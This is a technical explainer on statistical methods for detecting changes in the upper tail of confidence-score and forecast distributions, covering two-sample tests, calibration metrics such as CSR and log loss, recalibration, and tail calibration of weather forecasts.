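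The Mann–Whitney test and the t-test can give different results when scores cluster near the top of a scale, as confidence scores often do. *The use of bootstrap methods for analysing health-related quality of life outcomes* compares physical health scores in two groups of new mothers. The t-test gives a P value of 0.060 and Mann–Whitney gives 0.015. Wilcox points out that Mann–Whitney does not test medians, and in general it uses the wrong standard error.

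For the two versions with equal means, the Mann–Whitney test gives a highly significant result in the new version's favor. A random error from the new version outscores a random error from the old one only 25% of the time, because 75 of the new errors score lower than every old one. The ranks correctly show that most errors became less confident, but they don't show that a quarter of the errors crossed the threshold.

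The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the two cumulative distribution functions, $F_1$ and $F_2$, and takes the largest vertical gap between them:

$$D = \max_s |F_1(s)-F_2(s)|, \qquad D_{\text{crit}} \approx 1.36\,\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2}{n_1 n_2}}$$

A $D$ above the critical value is significant at the 5% level. For 100 errors in each group, the critical value is 0.192. The two versions with equal means have a $D$ of 0.75, reached at a score of 0.74, so KS detects the change that the t-test missed. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (Hong, Caldas and Liu, 2025) used the same formula to compare a model's survey answers with people's. Developers can also use KS to notice that a provider has silently replaced a model, as *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) did with measurements of the generated text.

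The KS test is much weaker in the tails. *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values* (Goldman and Kaplan, 2017) gives an extreme example in which the hypothesized distribution lies between 0 and 1 and 500 of 200,000 observations exceed one million, yet KS does not reject that distribution even at the 10% level. This happens because a sample's cumulative curve varies by chance most near the median and hardly at all near the ends. KS uses a single critical value for the whole curve, and a value large enough to allow for the noise in the middle is far too large at the ends.

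The Anderson–Darling test adds up squared gaps along the whole curve and gives those near the ends more weight. With $H$ as the cumulative distribution of both groups pooled,

$$A^2 = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\int \frac{(F_1-F_2)^2}{H(1-H)}\,dH$$

The denominator approaches zero at both ends, so a given gap counts for more there. Because the weights are symmetrical, some of the test's sensitivity goes to the lower tail, which cannot contain confident errors. *A Tail Sensitive Test for Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2012) proposes a test that emphasises the high and low ends separately.

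The Wasserstein distance measures how far the scores of one group would have to move to match the other. For scores on a line, Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, express it through the quantile functions. The simplest version is the average distance between them, which equals the area between the cumulative curves:

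$$W_1 = \int_0^1 |F_1^{-1}(q)-F_2^{-1}(q)|\,dq = \int |F_1(s)-F_2(s)|\,ds$$

For whole-number scores from 0 to 100, the area is a sum of 101 gaps. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) specified this sum in advance for comparing homework and exam marks. For the two versions with equal means, $W_1$ is 0.08, so the scores moved by eight points on average. A move from 0.50 to 0.52 adds as much to the distance as a move from 0.94 to 0.96, although only the second crosses the threshold.

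Hong and colleagues note that a Wasserstein distance is hard to judge without a baseline. It also has no universal critical value, because its chance variation depends on the shape of the distribution. A permutation test supplies the baseline by pooling the scores, randomly splitting them into two groups of the original sizes, recalculating the distance, and repeating this thousands of times. The P value is the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the real one. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can draw random numbers from a given distribution, and reports the distance in standard deviations above such a baseline.

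The main measure is the share of problems on which the KS test does not reject a model's 100 samples, using a very strict P value threshold of 0.0001. At that threshold, a gap of up to 0.22 between the cumulative curves passes, so a model could put 20 of its 100 samples in the wrong tail and still count as a match. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that two distributions are the same, particularly in the tails.

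### A tail test fixed in advance

Suppose a new version raises the confidence scores of only 3 of 100 errors, from below 0.90 to 0.99. The cumulative curves then differ by at most 0.03, far below the KS test's critical value of 0.192. The difference would be significant if about 20 of the 100 errors moved this way, or if the gap stayed at 0.03 but each group had about 4,100 errors.

A direct test counts the errors above a confidence cut-off in each group and compares the two proportions. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if the confident errors had fallen into the two groups at random. *MammoDiff*, a study of AI that detects abnormalities in mammograms, uses Fisher's test to compare how often an index falls above or below zero for cancerous and normal images, because the test doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation. The study also gives a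 confidence interval for the difference in proportions.

Three confident errors out of 100 against none gives a P value of 0.25, so Fisher's test misses this change too. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1 to 8 percentage points, so a serious deterioration remains possible. With nine errors out of 300 against none, the proportions are the same but P falls to 0.004. KS still misses the change at that sample size, where its critical value is 0.111.

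The table compares the tests on both examples. In the second example, the old version's 300 errors have confidence scores spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.90. The new version's errors are on different questions and follow the same pattern, except that nine, drawn evenly from across that range, score 0.99 instead.

| Test | Equal means, 100 errors each | Nine of 300 errors raised to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
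| t-test | $t$ = 0, P = 1 | $t$ = 0.9, P = 0.37 |
| Mann–Whitney | 0.25, P < 0.001 | 0.515, P = 0.52 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.75 (critical value 0.19) | 0.03 (critical value 0.11) |
| Anderson–Darling | about 55 (critical value 2.5) | about 0.5 (critical value 2.5) |
| Wasserstein | 0.08 (about 0.01 by chance) | 0.009 (about 0.01 by chance) |
| Fisher, errors above 0.95 | 25 against 0, P < 0.001 | 9 against 0, P = 0.004 |

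Only the tail test detects the change in the last column. It does so by ignoring scores below 0.95, so it would miss a shift of all errors from 0.60 to 0.90. Researchers also have to fix the cut-off before they see the scores. If they try 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 and report the most striking result, they have run four tests, and the P value they report is too low. The natural cut-off is the threshold at which the system acts without a check.

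A fixed cut-off can be too low to catch many errors. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* counts answers that models rated at 8 or more out of 10. GPT-4o gave such a rating to 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. The difference is significant (P = 0.03), but sending every answer rated below 8 to a human would have caught only four of the 71 errors.

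### Comparing quantiles

A test at one cut-off does not describe what happened elsewhere in the distribution. A shift function does, by subtracting one group's quantiles from the other's, usually at the nine deciles:

$$\Delta(q) = F_{\text{new}}^{-1}(q) - F_{\text{old}}^{-1}(q)$$

In the example with equal means, $\Delta$ is −0.04 at the first four deciles, −0.08 at the sixth and seventh, and +0.16 at the eighth and ninth. Most of the errors became less confident, while the top quarter became much more confident. Bootstrap intervals for these differences come from resampling each group with replacement a few thousand times, recomputing the differences each time, and taking the range that holds the middle 95% of results.

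Rousselet (2020) demonstrates the method on simulated data with 300 values per group. In one pair of groups, every decile differs by about 0.6. In another, the lower five deciles are nearly equal, and the difference then grows steadily up to the ninth. The bootstrap intervals for this second pair widen towards the higher deciles, where data are sparse. A t-test is highly significant for both pairs but doesn't reveal that the groups differ in a different way in each.

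Deciles can still miss important changes farther out in the tail. When the scores of nine out of 300 errors rise to 0.99, the ninth decile moves by only 0.01, while the 0.98 quantile rises from 0.89 to 0.99. That quantile depends on about the six highest scores, so its confidence interval will be wide. Wilcox and Sanchis-Segura (2025), in *Comparing Two Independent Groups*, instead examine the tails of the distribution of the difference between a random value from one group and a random value from the other.

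Quantile regression extends the comparison to cases where the groups also differ in other ways, for example if the new version received harder questions. To model the 0.95 quantile of an error's score $s_i$, with $v_i$ equal to 1 for the new version and $z_i$ measuring difficulty, it chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_i \rho_{0.95}\bigl(s_i-\beta_0-\beta_1 v_i-\beta_2 z_i\bigr), \qquad \rho_{\tau}(u)=\begin{cases}\tau u & u\ge 0\\ (\tau-1)u & u<0\end{cases}$$

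The loss weights a score above the fitted line 19 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the line up until about 5% of scores lie above it. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is then the change in the 0.95 quantile between versions at equal difficulty. Without $z_i$, it is the difference between the two groups' sample 0.95 quantiles. *Greater male than female variability in regional brain structure across the lifespan* uses a related machine-learning method, quantile regression forests, and compares the sexes after adjusting for age and scanner.

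The scores of the new version's errors stochastically dominate those of the old version's if $F_{\text{new}}(s) \le F_{\text{old}}(s)$ at every score $s$, with strict inequality somewhere. The new version then lets through at least as large a share of its errors as the old one at every threshold, so which version is worse doesn't depend on the threshold. Dominance also implies a higher mean, so if two different distributions have equal means, like those in the example, their cumulative distribution functions must cross, and which version is worse depends on the threshold.

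The same idea applies to right and wrong answers. A ROC curve plots the share of right answers above each confidence threshold against the share of wrong ones, and the AUROC is the area under it. Ramdas and colleagues note that the curve stays on or above the diagonal when one distribution dominates the other. An AUROC above 0.5 does not guarantee that the curve stays there. The ten answers in the opening section have an AUROC of 0.56, but the curve is below the diagonal at a threshold of 0.975, where one of the two wrong answers scores above the threshold and only one of the eight right ones does.

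### Ties, repeated questions and many tests

Most of these methods assume continuous scores, but stated confidence is far from continuous. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, every model stated its confidence in multiples of five above 80, with medians between 90 and 100. KS becomes conservative on such data, so it misses more real differences than its nominal error rate suggests. Quantiles jump from 0.95 to 1.00 when a few answers change. The exact wording of the cut-off also matters, because "above 0.95" and "0.95 or above" can differ by half of all answers.

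Permutation tests can handle tied scores because every shuffle contains the same tied values, and the Mann–Whitney test has a standard correction for ties. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) uses KS for continuous outputs and a chi-square test for discrete ones. The chi-square test compares the counts of each value but ignores the order of the values, so it treats a move from 0.90 to 0.95 like a move from 0.90 to 0.10.

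Repeated questions are a more serious problem, because the formulas treat every score as independent. The 1,965 items in the clinical benchmark are 655 questions in three wordings each. If a question has $m$ wordings whose scores have a correlation of $r$, the standard error of a mean has to be multiplied by

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

At a correlation of 1, the factor is 1.73, and a standard error that ignores it is 42% too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. To correct for this, the paper bootstraps by resampling whole questions, with all their wordings.

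When two versions answer the same $n$ questions, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) takes the difference $d_i$ on each question and uses $\sqrt{\text{Var}(d)/n}$ as the standard error. Taking differences removes the variation between easy and hard questions, so smaller changes become detectable. The equivalent for the tail is to count the questions where only the old version made a confident error and the questions where only the new one did.

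The last problem is that running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. Goldman and Kaplan warn that testing many quantiles at the 5% level can produce at least one false alarm 30% of the time when the two distributions are identical. Their own method tests every point at the same, much stricter level, which is about 0.5% when the overall false-alarm rate is held to 10% with 100 observations. This makes a search of the whole distribution much less sensitive than one planned test.

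For a handful of tests, simpler corrections are enough. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Holm's method starts with the smallest P value and relaxes the threshold at each step, but still controls the chance of even one false alarm. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg to every comparison a user runs, including those the user might prefer not to report.

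The choice of multiple-comparison correction matters for the clinical benchmark, where six of twelve t-tests gave P values below 0.05. Five of the six remain significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but only two, those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-72B, remain significant after Holm or Bonferroni. Qwen2-72B's mean confidence is 2.1 points higher when it is right than when it is wrong.

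## Measures of the tail

When a company acts without review on every answer scored above a cut-off, the most direct measure of its risk is the error rate among those answers. In the earlier example, with a cut-off of 0.95, this rate is 1% for Model B (5 of 500 answers) and 6% for Model C (30 of 500). Model A, which scores everything at 0.90, has no answers above the cut-off.

The share of all errors that lie above the cut-off is the proportion of mistakes that escape review. It is 0% for Model A, 5% for Model B and 30% for Model C. This share can differ widely from the error rate above the cut-off. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, scores only ten answers above 0.95 and gets five of those ten wrong. Its error rate above the cut-off is 50%, but only 5% of its errors escape review.

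Maximum calibration error is a poor substitute for either count. In Model C, the bins containing 0.81 and 0.99 tie for the largest gap, although only the second is overconfident. Martin-Maroto and colleagues describe a more careful earlier measure, TCE, which uses a binomial test to find the percentage of predictions whose miscalibration is unlikely to be due to chance. TCE would be 100% for Model C, because the answers at 0.81 contain too few errors and those at 0.99 contain too many.

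### How many cases a claim needs

Five errors in 500 answers do not establish an error rate of 1%, since another 500 answers might contain two errors or nine. An exact binomial bound gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the count. For $x$ errors in $n$ independent answers, the 95% upper bound is the rate $p$ at which $x$ or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}=0.05$$

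The upper bound for Model B is 2.1%, so its true error rate could be twice the 1% that a score of 0.99 implies. The matching lower bound for Model C is just over 4%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for its 30 errors.

With no errors at all, only the first term of the sum remains:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. A clean test of 100 answers therefore still allows an error rate of about 3%. To support a claim of 99.9% accuracy, a developer needs some 3,000 answers without a single error, and each error raises the number:

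| Claimed accuracy | Answers needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,290 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |

These counts include only answers above the cut-off. If a tenth of a system's answers score that high, collecting 3,000 of them takes a test with 30,000 questions. The answers must also be independent, so rewordings of one question do not count as separate cases. The answer key must be more accurate than the system is claimed to be. If experts mislabel one case in 200, a system that is right 99.9% of the time will appear to fail about six times in 1,000.

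### Log loss and the Brier score

Counts above a cut-off treat a wrong answer at 0.96 like one at 0.9999. Log loss distinguishes between them. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the actual result, so an answer with score $p$ costs

$$-\ln p \ \text{ if right}, \qquad -\ln(1-p) \ \text{ if wrong}$$

The Brier score for a single answer is at most 1, and a wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence already scores 0.81. Log loss has no maximum and rises by 2.3 each time the distance between a wrong answer's confidence and 1 shrinks tenfold. The last column of the table gives the inverse of that distance, which grows much faster than log loss.

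| Score of a wrong answer | Brier score | Log loss | 1 / (1 − score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 9.21 | 10,000 |

Model C's Brier score is only 1% worse than Model A's (0.091 against 0.090), but its log loss is 8% worse (0.350 against 0.325). Model B has the best log loss of the three, at 0.271.

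Log loss still mixes calibration with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. One way to isolate calibration is to compare the actual log loss with the log loss expected if the scores are accurate. For an answer with score $p$, the expected log loss is $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$. Models B and C use the same scores, so the expected average is 0.271 for both. Model B's actual log loss matches this average, and Model C's exceeds it by 0.079. Martin-Maroto and colleagues describe a measure called ECD that uses the same comparison.

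### The Calibrated Size Ratio

Martin-Maroto and colleagues argue that even this is too gentle on confident errors, because the distance between the score and 1 appears inside a logarithm. Their own measure, the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR), divides by that distance directly. Every wrong answer with confidence score $c_i$ contributes $1/(1-c_i)$, every right answer contributes 0, and CSR is the average over all $N$ answers:

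$$\text{CSR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}}\frac{1}{1-c_i}$$

A calibrated system gets exactly 1. If it gives $n$ answers the score $c$, then $n(1-c)$ of them are wrong. Each wrong answer contributes $1/(1-c)$, so together they contribute $n$, whatever the score. The contributions from all scores add up to $N$, and dividing by $N$ gives 1.

Model A has 100 errors at 0.90, which contribute 10 each, so its CSR is 1,000/1,000 = 1. Model B has 5 errors that contribute 100 each and 95 that contribute 5.26 each, for the same total and CSR. Model C has 30 errors that contribute 100 each and 70 that contribute 5.26 each, for a total of 3,368 and a CSR of about 3.4. A calibrated system would have to answer about 3.4 times as many questions to produce errors with this total, which is why the measure is called a "size ratio".

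Even a calibrated system will miss 1 by some amount in a finite sample. An answer with score $c$ contributes $1/(1-c)$ with probability $1-c$ and otherwise 0, which has a variance of $c/(1-c)$. The standard deviation of CSR under calibration is therefore

$$\sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{1-c_i}}$$

For Model C, $\sigma$ is 0.23, so its CSR is about 10 standard deviations too high.

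| Model | Error rate above 0.95 | Share of errors above 0.95 | ECE, ten bins | Log loss | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0% | 0 | 0.325 | 1 |
| B | 1% | 5% | 0 | 0.271 | 1 |
| C | 6% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.350 | 3.4 |

The paper also proves that a tiny expected calibration error (ECE) puts no limit on CSR. The proof starts with any set of predictions that contains at least one error and sets one error aside. It gives every other answer a score equal to the accuracy of its bin, so that no bin has a gap. (Bins in which every answer is right need scores slightly below 1, but this adjustment is small enough not to matter.) It then returns the error with a score of $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is very small. The error adds $(1-\delta)/N$ to ECE, which is less than $1/N$, but adds $1/(N\delta)$ to CSR, which grows without limit as $\delta$ shrinks. With 1,000 answers and one error at 0.999999,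 ECE is below 0.001 and CSR is at least 1,000.

CSR is at least the overall error rate divided by 1 minus the mean score of the errors, so readers can often calculate a minimum from published averages. If a model is right 70% of the time and its errors have a mean score of 0.90, its CSR is at least 0.30/0.10 = 3.

### Where the ratio breaks down

An error with a score of exactly 1 makes CSR infinite, which is defensible because a score of 1 means that an error is impossible. Correct answers with a score of exactly 1 add nothing to the sum but still count in $N$, so they pull CSR below 1 even when the scores are accurate. Martin-Maroto and colleagues therefore require every score to be below 1, a condition that language models break whenever they state 100% confidence. Researchers could replace a stated 100% with 99.5%, the lowest value that rounds to it, but CSR would then depend on that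 choice.

CSR is also noisy when many scores are close to 1. In simulations with perfectly calibrated scores, most of them close to 1, its standard deviation averaged 11.7 with 100 answers and 10.1 with 100,000. The extra data barely helped because larger samples contain scores even closer to 1, and each of these adds a very large term to the variance. For another such distribution, CSR averaged 0.48 instead of 1 in samples of 100, because most samples contained no extreme error and so had a low CSR. A rare sample that did contain one would have an extremely high CSR.

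Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel in CSR, too. CSR is the average, across groups of answers with equal scores, of the ratio of the actual error rate to the rate implied by the score. Model C's 3.4 is the average of 6 at a score of 0.99 and 0.74 at 0.81. Suppose another model makes 10 errors in 500 answers at 0.99 and none in 500 at 0.81. Its ratios are 2 and 0, which average to a perfect CSR of 1, even though its confident answers are wrong twice as often as their scores imply. Computing CSR only for answers above the cut-off prevents this.

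The paper converts CSR into a "risk probability", $P_{\text{risk}}=\Phi(z)$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which CSR exceeds 1 and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is one minus a one-sided P value, so it depends on sample size. It is not the probability that a system's scores are risky. A model of particle-physics data had a CSR of only 1.07 but a $P_{\text{risk}}$ of 99.7%, while a breast-cancer model with a small test set had a CSR of 2.49 and a $P_{\text{risk}}$ of 91%.

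Relying on the bell curve can also overstate the evidence. The text classifier from the earlier example, which scores 1,000 documents at 0.99 and gets 20 wrong, has a CSR of 2 and a $z$ of 3.2. The bell curve gives a P value of 0.0007, but an exact binomial calculation gives about 0.003. In the paper's simulations with 100 answers, calibrated scores exceeded three standard deviations in 0.7% of runs, five times as often as the bell curve predicts.

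Model A has a CSR of 1, but its scores are not useful because they are all the same. Martin-Maroto and colleagues therefore pair CSR with confidence-weighted accuracy, the share of total confidence assigned to correct answers. It is 0.900 for Model A, 0.909 for Model B and 0.904 for Model C. The differences are small because even the less confident answers from Models B and C have a score of 0.81.

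### Isotonic and Platt recalibration

Recalibration is supposed to correct overconfidence, but it can also create confident errors. Two common methods fit a curve to held-out data. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two fitted numbers, $a$ and $b$, and turns a raw score $s$ into

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Isotonic regression can fit any step function that never decreases. It sorts the held-out answers by score, merges neighbouring groups whenever accuracy would otherwise fall as the score rises, and gives each final group its observed accuracy. If the top group contains 30 answers and all are right, every future answer in that range gets a score of exactly 1, even though 30 correct answers out of 30 are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

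Martin-Maroto and colleagues trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on fifteen datasets. They computed the scores' CSR on test data before and after each kind of recalibration, and counted a set of scores as risky if its CSR was more than one standard deviation above 1.

| Scores | Risky datasets, of 15 | More than three standard deviations high | Mean CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
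| Raw | 6 | 2 | 1.12 |
| Isotonic | 11 | 10 | 326,167 |
| Platt | 3 | 0 | 0.90 |

By the bell curve, about 16% of calibrated systems would exceed a limit of one standard deviation by chance. That is two or three in fifteen, so the result for Platt scaling is no worse than we would expect from perfect calibration. A wine-quality dataset appears in all three counts with identical figures, which suggests that neither method changed the scores on it. Without that dataset, the counts are 5, 10 and 2.

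The very large mean for isotonic regression depends on a cap the researchers chose. They limited all scores to $1-10^{-8}$ to avoid dividing by zero, so each error at the cap adds 100 million divided by $N$ to the CSR. The published CSR and standard deviation are precise enough to recover the underlying counts. In the breast-cancer data, isotonic regression pushed 111 of 114 test cases to the cap, including all three errors, which gives a CSR of 2.6 million. In the diabetes data, it pushed 17 of 154 cases to the cap, including one error.

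On the forest-cover data, isotonic regression cut ECE from 0.022 to 0.002 but raised CSR from 0.62 to 2,583. The high CSR came from three errors among about 14,500 answers at the cap, in a test set of roughly 116,000 cases. That is an error rate of 0.02%, low enough that many companies would gladly act on those answers. Had the cap been 0.9999, one or two errors would have been expected and three would have been unremarkable. A high CSR is therefore a reason to examine the top of the scale, and the number of errors there shows how serious the problem is.

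Platt scaling avoids false certainty because its curve never reaches 1. However, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it raised ECE from 0.003 to 0.010 and left a CSR of 0.57, which indicates underconfidence. A compromise is to keep isotonic regression but cap its top score according to the group's size. Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, would give the group of 30 clean cases a score of 31/32, or 0.97.

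### Forecasts of extreme outcomes

The probability integral transform (PIT) is the standard calibration check for forecasts of quantities such as temperatures or insurance losses, where the tail consists of extreme outcomes. If $F$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and $y$ is the value that occurs, the PIT is $F(y)$, the percentile of the outcome within the forecast. For calibrated forecasts, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of outcomes fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution.

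An even overall spread of PIT values can hide forecast errors that cancel out. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* illustrates this with an "unfocused" forecaster. To apply the same method to temperatures, suppose the daily maximum is always equally likely to lie anywhere between 20 and 30 °C. On a random half of days, the forecaster spreads the probability evenly from 10 to 30 °C, and on the other half from 20 to 40 °C. On the first kind of day, outcomes always land in the upper half of the forecast range, giving PIT values from 0.5 to 1. On the second kind, they land in the lower half, giving values from 0 to 0.5. Together, the PIT values are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

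Days above 28 °C make up 20% of the total. The forecaster gives them a 10% chance on half of all days and a 60% chance on the other half, an average of 35%. Anyone who relied on these forecasts for heat warnings would expect far too many hot days, even though the forecasts passed the standard check.

The paper, by Allen and colleagues, splits tail calibration into two parts. Occurrence is whether outcomes exceed a high level $t$ as often as the forecasts imply. Severity is whether the forecasts correctly describe how far above $t$ the outcome goes once it gets there. The check for severity is the excess PIT, the percentile of the outcome within the part of the forecast above $t$:

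$$z=\frac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}, \qquad y>t$$

These values should also be evenly spread between 0 and 1. In the temperature example, they are for the forecasts that end at 30 °C. For the forecasts that run up to 40 °C, every hot day falls in the lowest sixth of the predicted tail, because 30 °C is a sixth of the way from 28 to 40. The example fails the checks for both occurrence and severity.

Allen and colleagues tested this on 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. They corrected a weather model's output with two statistical methods, one based on a logistic distribution and the other on a generalised extreme value distribution, which allows heavier rain. Both methods looked reliable on the overall check, and the logistic version was about 1% more accurate on a standard score. But for rainfall above 10 and 15 mm, the logistic forecasts were badly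 miscalibrated because their tails were too light.

The extreme value version did much better, but it wasn't perfect. At 10 mm, a test of severity gave a P value of 0.01, and at 15 mm, a test of occurrence gave 0.04. The tests assume independent cases, but a single storm can hit many stations, so these P values may exaggerate the remaining problems.

A test can also miss the tail because it measures only the middle of the distribution. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five models that forecast time series from many fields. On most datasets their calibration error was near or below 5 percentage points, better than two older methods. That error is an average over the quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9, so a forecast could badly misjudge the highest or lowest tenth of outcomes without changing the measured error.

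Developers can penalise tail errors during training, but this can make overall calibration worse. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* tested this on wind speed forecasts at 124 British weather stations, with 12.5 metres per second as the threshold for the tail. For the simplest of three models, a direct penalty reduced tail miscalibration by 65% but made overall calibration 187% worse and accuracy 5% worse. Giving high wind speeds extra weight in the accuracy score instead reduced tail miscalibration by 45%, made overall calibration 14% worse and left accuracy almost unchanged. The 187% figure is large partly because the original model had little overall miscalibration.

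### Correcting the tail after training

Many organisations cannot retrain the forecasting model they use. For them, Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, propose PostTail, a form of recalibration that works on finished forecasts. The user chooses the level $t$ in advance and sets aside past forecasts whose outcomes are known. The method then has five steps:

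1. For every held-out forecast, record the predicted chance of exceeding $t$, which is $p=1-F(t)$, and whether the outcome did exceed it.
2. Fit a smooth curve $r$ that turns the predicted chance into a corrected one. PostTail uses beta calibration, a relative of Platt scaling with three fitted numbers: $\text{logit}\,r(p)=c+a\ln p-b\ln(1-p)$.
3. For the held-out cases that exceeded $t$, compute the excess PIT values and their cumulative distribution $\hat H$.
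4. Blend $\hat H$ with a straight line, which stands for no correction, to get the severity curve $s(u)=(1-\lambda)u+\lambda\hat H(u)$. The experiments on real data use $\lambda=0.9$.
5. Rebuild each new forecast from the two corrections.

With $p'=r(p)$ as the corrected chance of exceeding $t$, the new forecast is

$$F'(y)=\begin{cases}(1-p')\,\dfrac{F(y)}{F(t)} & y\le t\\[2ex] 1-p'+p'\,s\!\left(\dfrac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}\right) & y>t\end{cases}$$

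Below $t$, the forecast is only rescaled, so the relative chances of ordinary outcomes stay the same. Above $t$, both the total probability and its distribution change.

In the temperature example, $r$ would turn the predicted chances of 10% and 60% into the correct 20%. Severity is harder to correct because PostTail fits one curve $s$ to all hot days together. In that pool, 58% of the excess PIT values lie in the lowest sixth. If $s$ matches the pool exactly, the forecasts that run up to 40 °C improve. Given a hot day, the probability they assign to temperatures between 28 and 30 °C rises from 17% to 58%, though the truth is 100%. The forecasts that end at 30 °C get worse, because their tail was already right and the curve now puts 58% of its probability in the first third of a degree above 28 °C. Both groups end up wrong, but their errors cancel in the average, just as the cancelling of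 errors hid the original problem. Shahroudi and Kull acknowledge that their guarantees hold only on average across forecasts.

The tests of PostTail used eight standard datasets, with the level set so that about 10% of training outcomes exceeded it. They compared PostTail with a global method, which adjusts the whole distribution with a single curve. The models were trained in one of three ways: for general accuracy, for accuracy with extra weight on the tail, or with a penalty for tail miscalibration. The table shows miscalibration in percentage points, so lower is better.

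| Training | Tail: uncorrected | Tail: global method | Tail: PostTail | Overall: uncorrected | Overall: global method | Overall: PostTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General accuracy | 17.4 | 16.5 | 13.6 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Extra weight on the tail | 16.6 | 16.6 | 12.9 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Tail penalty | 15.0 | 16.1 | 13.4 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

PostTail has the lowest tail error in every row, and the global method has the lowest overall error. In 120 paired comparisons, PostTail had the lower tail error in 80 and the lower overall error in 46. The global method increased tail error even in the model trained to protect the tail. PostTail slightly reduced that model's accuracy but improved the accuracy of the other two.

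The remaining tail errors of around 13 points are large, but some of that is noise. The smallest of the eight datasets, on yacht design, has 308 cases. A tenth of them serve as test data and a tenth of those exceed the level, which leaves about three extreme cases per test. The severity curve has little to go on either. With $m$ extreme cases in the held-out data, the 95% bound on the error of $\hat H$ is

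$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2m}}$$

This comes to 0.61 for five cases and 0.14 for a hundred, on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulations with very few extreme cases, the correction could make forecasts worse. Shahroudi and Kull reduced the harm by correcting less when there were fewer cases. As with confident errors, the number of cases in the tail is the limiting factor, not the size of the dataset.

### The forecaster's dilemma

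A seemingly obvious way to judge forecasts of disasters is to look at the disasters and ask who predicted them. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show why this rewards exaggeration. They simulated 10,000 outcomes that followed a standard bell curve. A third of the variance came from a signal that forecasters could observe, and the rest was unpredictable. The ideal forecast used the signal correctly, the unconditional forecast ignored it, and the "extremist" forecast took the ideal one and added 2.5, a huge bias. Lower scores are better:

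| Forecast | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, top 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes | Weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, is the Brier score added up over every level that the outcome could exceed. The extremist forecast has by far the worst CRPS across all cases but the best on the top 5% of outcomes. When the outcome is 2, the ideal forecast's mean averages 0.67 and the extremist's averages 3.17, which is slightly closer. The ideal forecast is too low in such cases because extreme outcomes are partly due to chance, which no forecast can predict. The effect disappears when the signal is strong enough to make extremes predictable.

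If people judge forecasters only after catastrophes, the forecasters' safest strategy is to always predict catastrophe. Lerch and colleagues connect this problem to the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, but an appeals court later acquitted them.

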